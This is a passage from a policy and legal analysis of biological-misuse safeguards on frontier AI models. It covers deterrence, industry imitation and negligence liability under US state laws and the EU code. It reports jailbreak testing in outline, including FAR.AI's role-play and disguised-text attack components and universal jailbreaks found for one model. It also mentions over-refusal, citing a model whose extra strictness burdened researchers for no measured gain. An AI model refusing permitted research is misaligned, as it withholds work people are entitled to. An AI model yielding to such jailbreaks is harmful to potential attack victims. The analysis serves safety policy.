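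A single message can show that a warning may attract the wrong person, but not how often this happens, because people who were put off by a warning or never noticed it leave no such record. The case also predates AI models that can give a poorly funded group advice it would otherwise need from a specialist. The same warning could be more dangerous now if lack of expertise was part of what stopped al-Qaeda, but AI would change less if the main obstacle was getting the strain.

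The two effects can be put into one calculation. Suppose publicity raises the number of attempts by a share m, and the safeguard lowers each attempt's chance of success by a share s. The overall risk falls only if

(1 + m) × (1 − s) < 1

If publicity about a safeguard doubles the number of attempts, it cancels the benefit of halving each attempt's chance of success. If publicity adds 10 percent more attempts, the safeguard must cut the chance of success by a little over 9 percent to compensate. If publicity deters more people than it attracts, even a safeguard with no direct effect lowers the risk. Nobody has measured how announcing a safeguard changes the number of attempts. Righetti assumes that attempts by graduates would double, but that assumption is about awareness of AI's help, not publicity about safeguards.

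The wording of a company's public statements can attract or deter attackers. "Our model could help a beginner build a weapon" emphasizes how easy building one has become, which is what interested al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri. "We review suspicious biology requests and report some users to the police" emphasizes the risk to the attacker. Regulators need to know about the danger as well as the monitoring, but a company can give them the details privately and tell the public mainly about the monitoring.

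Even if a classifier blocks nobody and attackers learn how to beat it, deterrence can survive if people still read the alerts. If the company is also bluffing about the monitoring, deterrence lasts only until attackers find out, and they might then see a well-known model with no working safeguards as an opportunity. The advertising effect remains after a safeguard fails, because a company can't make people forget its warning that the weapon has become easier to build.

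### Rivals: imitation or the same test results

In 2025 three leading developers strengthened their biological safeguards within a few months of one another.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 3.7 without its stronger protections but expects that later models may need them |
| April | Researchers publish the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 beats 94 percent of expert virologists |
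| May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections and Claude Sonnet 4 without them |
| June | OpenAI warns that its coming models will bring a higher risk of bioweapons |
| July | OpenAI activates stronger biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent |
| August | Google takes precautionary measures with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

Anthropic called its protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and designed them to resist sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic admitted that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them and said it might remove them if the model didn't. That made the activation a weaker commitment than a permanent one. Anthropic still accepted some drawbacks, because the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

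The order of events fits the idea that Anthropic prompted the others. Anthropic acted first and hoped that its detailed report would help companies attempting similar protections. OpenAI's warning came a month later. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's step when reporting that warning, so the connection was at least visible to journalists.

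There is better evidence that the companies were responding to similar results. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* describes how the virology test covered several leading models. The model that clearly outperformed the virologists, o3, was OpenAI's own, so OpenAI didn't need to learn from Anthropic that models were becoming good at biology. Transformer reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test how much their models help with weapons, and that they share some of the most common tests. Safeguards also take time to prepare. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work before it had a model that required the protections. OpenAI's June post described monitoring that was already running across its products, and the company is unlikely to have built all of it in the four weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

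Similar test results could still explain why the companies acted, while Anthropic's example could have affected when or how openly they acted. Internal documents could settle this, particularly if they showed that a company changed a launch decision after Anthropic made its own. The low refusal rates of open-weight models in BioTIER suggest that neither the test results nor Anthropic's example led every developer to act, though some of those models may also have been less capable at biology.

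One company's safeguard can make it cheaper for a rival to adopt its own. Suppose a strict filter would cost a company $30 million in lost customers if its rivals had none, but only $5 million if they had filters too, because frustrated customers would have nowhere better to go. A company that valued the filter at $10 million would install it only after its rivals did. The rivals' filters would have this effect even if they stopped no attackers, as long as they also frustrated ordinary customers. Anthropic's earlier policy applied the same logic to the opposite case, allowing weaker safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them.

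Even if Anthropic's safeguard had stopped nobody, a rival's safeguard inspired by it could still work. But once the weakness became known, companies that had followed Anthropic's example might conclude that an announcement and a cheap filter were enough, and see less reason to keep paying for something better. OpenAI and Google would have less excuse for this if they had adopted safeguards because of their own test results, which would be just as worrying after Anthropic's classifier had failed.

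## How safeguards shape the legal standard of care

If someone uses an AI model in a biological attack, the victims may sue the model's developer. A court would compare the developer's safeguards with what a reasonable developer would have done, and rivals' safeguards would be part of the evidence. One developer's classifier can therefore raise or lower the standard of care for others. No known case has tested this, so the analysis must start from general rules, which vary between US states.

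### Negligence and two shipping cases

Victims would most likely sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. They would have to prove four things:

- The company had a duty to take care to avoid harming people like them.
- It breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. That level of precaution is the standard of care.
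- The breach caused the harm, so that the harm would probably not have happened otherwise.
- They suffered damage that the law recognizes, such as injury, death or lost property.

Safeguards matter most to the second point. Two opinions by Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, explain how American courts think about it. Both involved shipping accidents, and state courts don't have to follow them in injury cases, but they have been very influential.

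In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because a receiver was cheap and would have given warning. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts therefore treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but decide for themselves what reasonable care requires.

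*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) shows how a court can decide for itself. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping an attendant aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break loose (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbor was crowded and barges were constantly being moved. He didn't require an attendant around the clock, since even a man who lives on a barge has to go ashore sometimes. The burden therefore includes more than money, and for an AI safeguard it would include the work that researchers lose to over-refusal.

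### What a safeguard's effect can justify

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose a biological attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and a safeguard lowers the annual chance of one from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The expected saving is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

A developer would look careless if it refused to spend $200 million a year on this safeguard, but not if it refused to spend $2 billion. A safeguard that doesn't lower the chance of harm justifies no spending, even if many companies use it.

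The same calculation applies to the two illustrative safeguards that differed in how easily attackers could switch to another model. By Righetti's central estimates, AI without safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an engineered epidemic. The table again uses a figure of $1 trillion for harm.

| Safeguard | Fall in the annual chance | Highest annual cost it justifies |
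|---|---|---|
| Leaky, but hard to replace with another model | about 0.38 points | about $3.8 billion |
| Strict, but easy to replace | about 0.04 points | about $400 million |
| No effect | 0 | $0 |

A judge shouldn't take these figures as precise. If AI added no risk, which Righetti's wide range allows, every figure in the last column would be zero. Each side in a lawsuit could find an expert to support its preferred number.

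In the RefusalBench comparison, Claude Opus 4.7's extra strictness raised the burden on researchers without any measured gain in protection. On that evidence, a court would have no reason to require developers to be that strict.

An AI developer could argue that a classifier would have made little difference because attackers could have used a rival's model instead. Judge Learned Hand didn't face this problem in The T.J. Hooper, since a radio protected a tug's barges whether or not other tugs had one. If courts accepted this argument from every developer, the law wouldn't require any of them to have a classifier.

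### From common practice to a minimum standard

A safeguard that offers only partial protection can still make a developer that omits it look careless. Suppose three of five leading developers run a classifier that makes most novices give up, and a fourth releases an equally capable model without one. Victims could point to the three as proof that the classifier is practical and affordable. The fourth developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that experts can beat classifiers, because a precaution doesn't have to stop every accident to be reasonable.

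FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested how much it costs to break different models, has turned this kind of comparison into a written standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a floor built from defenses that other developers already use. The first version lists 67 jailbreak building blocks, such as role-play and disguised text, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must keep any known or easily found attack of this kind from reliably producing practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

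A model can pass and still be unsafe, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and the standard covers only misuse. They consider failure much more informative, because it means people can easily break the model in ways that better engineering would prevent. This is close to what a plaintiff must prove to establish breach. At least two of the four developers in FAR.AI's tests met that level of resistance, which is more support from industry practice than Judge Hand had for requiring radios on tugboats.

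A safeguard failure would still have to be relevant to the harm. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in other areas, but expert-guided testing found none for biology. In a lawsuit over a biological attack, xAI could reasonably argue that a safeguard failure in cybersecurity was irrelevant. A court could also reject FAR.AI's standard altogether, since FAR.AI has no legal authority.

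Neither industry nor government has produced a close counterpart. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes emerging practices for implementing and assessing safeguards, including those against biological misuse. It is useful evidence of custom because developers fund the Forum, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. AISI's principles describe how to evaluate safeguards and don't set a minimum either. In the United States, NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, last revised in January 2025, recommends voluntary practices.

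The research organization GovAI goes further toward a common scale. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with how often their models refuse harmless requests. It also recommends separate reports for each way a company offers a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine these results and show which attackers a safeguard is adequate against. A court could use such a scale to compare a developer with its rivals, but it is only a proposal.

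Evidence of custom is much stronger for publishing a safety policy than for using any particular safeguard. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish a policy and four more joined later, but only twelve companies had published one by 2025.

The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to reports by the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. Because the accord is voluntary and custom depends on what companies do, the signatures alone prove little. If most of the six signatories appointed independent auditors, a plaintiff could fairly ask why another developer hadn't. Even then, the accord would be poor evidence that reasonable developers use a biology classifier.

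### What current laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for the largest developers. The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed version that preceded the signed act. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

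Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. None of the laws specifies how well a safeguard has to work, so a developer can meet the framework requirement by promising very little and keeping its promise.

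The laws are stricter about honesty. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is close to a legal version of test 6, and it could apply to a company that called its model "bioweapon-proof" after testers had bypassed its safeguards.

The definition of catastrophic risk also deals with part of the substitution problem. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from another source, unless that source is a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This exclusion applies to the duties in these laws, and a court deciding an ordinary negligence claim could treat substitution differently.

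Obeying these laws doesn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. All three state that their duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. The laws also don't give victims a new way to sue. Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations.

Victims could still use a violation as evidence, since courts in many states treat breaking a safety law as proof, or partial proof, of breach. The violation would have to be connected to the attack. Switching off a classifier that the developer had promised in its framework might have helped an attacker, while failing to post a document wouldn't have. Legislators in California and New York also declared safety frameworks "an industry best practice" and wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".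 A plaintiff's lawyer would probably quote these findings, though they don't create a duty.

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, but no developer has to undergo one. An early draft would have given certified developers a defense against injury claims. Under the signed version, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant to a lawsuit but "not conclusive", which is essentially how *The T.J. Hooper* treats custom. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't create liability by itself.

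The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, though under its own terms following it isn't conclusive evidence. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. This is more demanding than anything in the three state laws, but the code doesn't set a numerical minimum. Victims' claims for compensation depend on national law and on the EU's separate rules for defective products.

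| Law | What it requires of developers | Effect on a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; penalties up to $1 million per violation | No protection for compliance; a violation may help victims |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same; a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible |
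| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same; audit reports could become evidence |
| California SB 813, system due by January 2028 | Nothing; audits are voluntary | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signing the code is optional | No immunity; national and product liability law decide |

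*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended New York law on March 27, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the penalties and dates in the signed Illinois act.

### How a weak measure becomes accepted practice

A safeguard that stops nobody can still help a developer defend itself in court. Suppose a well-known developer installs a pathogen-name filter as weak as the invented "biosecurity shield". Rivals copy it because it is cheap. An industry group lists it among common practices, companies include it in the frameworks the law requires them to publish, and auditors check that it is running. After an attack, an expert can truthfully testify that the defendant followed common practice, even though nobody measured whether the filter worked.

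Several current rules make this sequence easier. The three state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing industry standards and to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems best, but their employers benefit if the standard matches what they already do.

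*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the state's yearly audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. The engrossed text protects the auditor's independence well, since the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other and payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor mainly determines whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means whether it published a framework and followed it. An audit could therefore find full compliance without establishing whether the safeguards stop anyone, and jurors who hear only that the company passed might not realize that.

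Laws that accept compliance with another jurisdiction's rules could spread weak measures. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This would spare companies duplicate work, but any gap in the European requirements would carry over to Illinois.

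*The T.J. Hooper* lets a court reject an industry custom if someone proves that it is useless. Under *Carroll Towing*, the pathogen filter would not count as a precaution because it doesn't lower the probability of an attack. Plaintiffs would need test results to make that argument, and developers hold most of them. A useless custom would be even harder to challenge if courts treated AI developers like doctors. In malpractice cases, many courts have traditionally let the profession's own custom define reasonable care, and that rule would protect any developer that followed a weak industry norm.

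The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government define the safety outcomes it wants and license private auditors to enforce them, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. If an outcome were specific, such as a maximum share of novices who get complete answers in a realistic test, a filter that stopped nobody would fail no matter how many companies used it. Someone would have to keep updating the test, or developers would learn to pass it without stopping real attackers.

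### Causation, criminals and open weights

Victims who prove that a developer was careless usually also have to show that, with reasonable safeguards, the attack would more likely than not have failed or never happened. This is hard to show when a safeguard offers only partial protection. The leaky safeguard in the earlier example removes 45 percent of the AI-added risk. Leaving it out could be plainly careless if it cost much less than $3.8 billion a year, but on those averages alone, the safeguard would probably not have prevented a given attack. The strict safeguard with easy substitution would be far less likely to have prevented it, since it removes only about 5 percent of that risk.

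Evidence about the attacker could affect whether a plaintiff can prove that a safeguard's failure caused the harm. If chat logs show that a novice relied on one model for months and made no progress before its safeguards failed, a jury might conclude that a working classifier would have stopped the project. But the logs might also show that the novice had already found a permissive open-weight model, which could weaken that conclusion. Developers usually control this evidence, and it may not exist if they have agreed to keep no records. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery even when the chance was below 50 percent, but they have mostly limited this rule to medical cases.

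The attacker's crime is another obstacle to holding a developer liable. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and a developer would argue that the attacker alone was to blame. Courts make exceptions, particularly when the defendant's conduct increased the danger. A crime also doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, and these safeguards are supposed to prevent biological misuse. A company that has publicly warned that its model could help an attacker would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to warn less, although the state disclosure laws limit how much they can leave out.

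A jury might still assign most of the fault to the attacker, and in some states the developer would then pay only its own share of some or all of the damages. Regardless, no developer could pay $1 trillion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company less reason to prevent the largest disasters than the *Carroll Towing* comparison suggests it should have.

A company loses control of an open-weight model once it releases it, so the main question is whether it should have released the model at all, or in what form. The three state laws cover such releases if the model is large enough, because they define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy. They don't cover smaller models, which California's legislators acknowledged may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. It may also be difficult to win damages from a foreign developer.

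An open-weight developer could argue that someone else removed the safeguards before the attacker used the model. That would be a weak excuse if the developer knew how easily people can remove them. Victims might compare filtering training data to the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, where a court held a tug owner liable for not supplying working ones. They could point out that filtering took little compute and was comparatively durable in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. But a developer could reasonably question whether results from small models hold for a large one. Keeping the model closed would be a more reliable precaution but a much greater burden, because legitimate researchers would lose the open version.
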